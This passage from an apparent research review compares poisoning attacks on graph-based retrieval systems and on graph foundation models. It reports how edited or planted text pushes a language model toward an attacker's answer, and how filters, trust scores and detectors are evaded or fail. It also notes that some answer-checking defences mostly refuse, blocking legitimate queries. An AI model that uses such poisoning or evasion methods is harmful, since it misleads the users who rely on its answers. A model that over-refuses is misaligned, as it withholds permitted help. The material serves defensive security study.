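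GRAGPoison did much worse in their tests than in its own paper, with average success rates of 54% for the first kind of search and 11% for the second. On MuSiQue, which both papers used, it still reached 80% with the first kind. The gap therefore comes mostly from other questions and the second kind of search, and the 98% figure is weak evidence of how the attack would do elsewhere.

An attacker may be able to edit existing documents, such as Wikipedia articles, instead of adding new text. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*. One of their attacks rewrites the passages that matter most to a chosen question, and it succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*. It changed an average of 155 of the book's 94,496 words, and as few as 48. Chen and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison because it requires access to the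 documents, which an attacker would have for Wikipedia but not for a company's private files.

Another attack by Wen and colleagues makes pronouns and names slightly ambiguous, so that the language model no longer links mentions of the same person or thing. Changing 60 of the 134,072 words in an article on the Russo-Ukrainian war reduced question-answering accuracy from 95% to 50%. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so one question moves accuracy by several points, but the fall is too large to be chance.

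### Filters, trust and refusals

Most defences against these text attacks had little effect. Rewording the question before the search lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by at most three points, and a filter for unnatural text performed close to chance on poison written by a strong language model. Three standard defences lowered KEPo's success rate by less than one point. The detectors that Wen and colleagues tried missed most of the edited passages.

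Information about each passage's source was more useful. When Liang and colleagues labelled each passage with a trust score, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones, GRAGPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, they already knew which passages were poisoned. A real defender would have to judge the sources, and the scores would not help if an attacker edited a trusted page.

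The November 2026 master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested both attack and defence on official UK building guidance, where a wrong answer might be an unsafe width for an escape stair. The hypotheses were registered before the first attack, and an attack counted as a success only if the answer gave the attacker's value, left out the correct one and was not a refusal. Poisoned passages succeeded on 33 of 150 questions. An attack on shared relations, modelled on GRAGPoison, succeeded on 22, although it was predicted to do better. These much lower rates come from one system and one set of documents, and the strict scoring accounts for some of the difference.

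The thesis also found that a defence can appear to stop an attack by refusing to answer. Every combination of defences that checked answers against their cited evidence refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and lost up to 74 points of accuracy on clean data. A filter that accepted passages only from listed documents barely reduced performance in the main test, but it did not inspect the descriptions stored in the graph. When the researcher left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the language model through those descriptions in 14 of 16 cases, and poisoned text can get through the same way. An attack success rate for such a system means little without the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean data.

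### One model for many graphs

A graph foundation model is trained once and then applied to many different graphs, such as citation networks and online shops. To do this, it converts every graph into a common internal form before making a prediction. Kumar and Mishra attacked this step in six public models in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (July 2026). Their attacker acts after training and changes features, links or text, depending on the model. The table shows the share of a model's accuracy that attacks on its real inputs removed.

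| Model | What the attacker changes | Highest loss on any dataset | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | Node features | 98% | 76% |
| ZeroG | Descriptions of the classes | 69% | 32% |
| OFA | Descriptions of the classes | 63% | 59% |
| AnyGraph | Links | 47% | 31% |
| OpenGraph | Links | 30% | 17% |

Three models lost at least half their correct predictions in the worst case, and two did so on average. The researchers could attack the sixth model, GFT, only by changing its internal numbers directly, which no outside attacker can do. ZeroG and OFA compare every node with a written description of each class, so editing one description affects all nodes in the class. An attacker would need access to those descriptions, which differs from owning a few accounts.

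The figures for the last two models in the table may be too low, because Metattack and PGD, which were designed on an ordinary GCN, did more damage to OpenGraph than the new attack did. On the other hand, Kumar and Mishra did not require their changes to be hard to notice, so their attacker may be stronger than a real one.

Two attempts to make the models more robust failed. Rescaling GraphAny's internal values reduced the accuracy loss from 38% to 11% under the original attack, but an adaptive attack, made with knowledge of the defence, raised it to 39%. Adding random noise to GFT increased the loss from 49% to 68% even without an adaptive attack, because the noise itself pushed nodes into the wrong internal category.

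Detecting attacks worked better. The detector learns where clean inputs usually fall in the model's internal space and flags inputs that fall elsewhere. With a threshold that flags 5% of clean inputs, it caught essentially all attacks on GraphAny and GFT. An attacker who tried to stay close to clean inputs partly evaded the detector on GraphAny, but removed only 12% of the accuracy instead of 37%. On GFT, the detector still worked well against an adaptive attack.

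On ZeroG, the detector caught only 8% of attacked inputs at the same threshold. Clean inputs to ZeroG are spread over many internal directions, so an altered one does not stand out. The adaptive attack on ZeroG was easier to detect than the original, but this does not help a defender, because an attacker could use the original. The GFT result involves changes that no real attacker can make, so GraphAny is the only one of the three models on which the detector caught a realistic attack. As with earlier detectors, researchers outside the team still need to check the result with an adaptive test.
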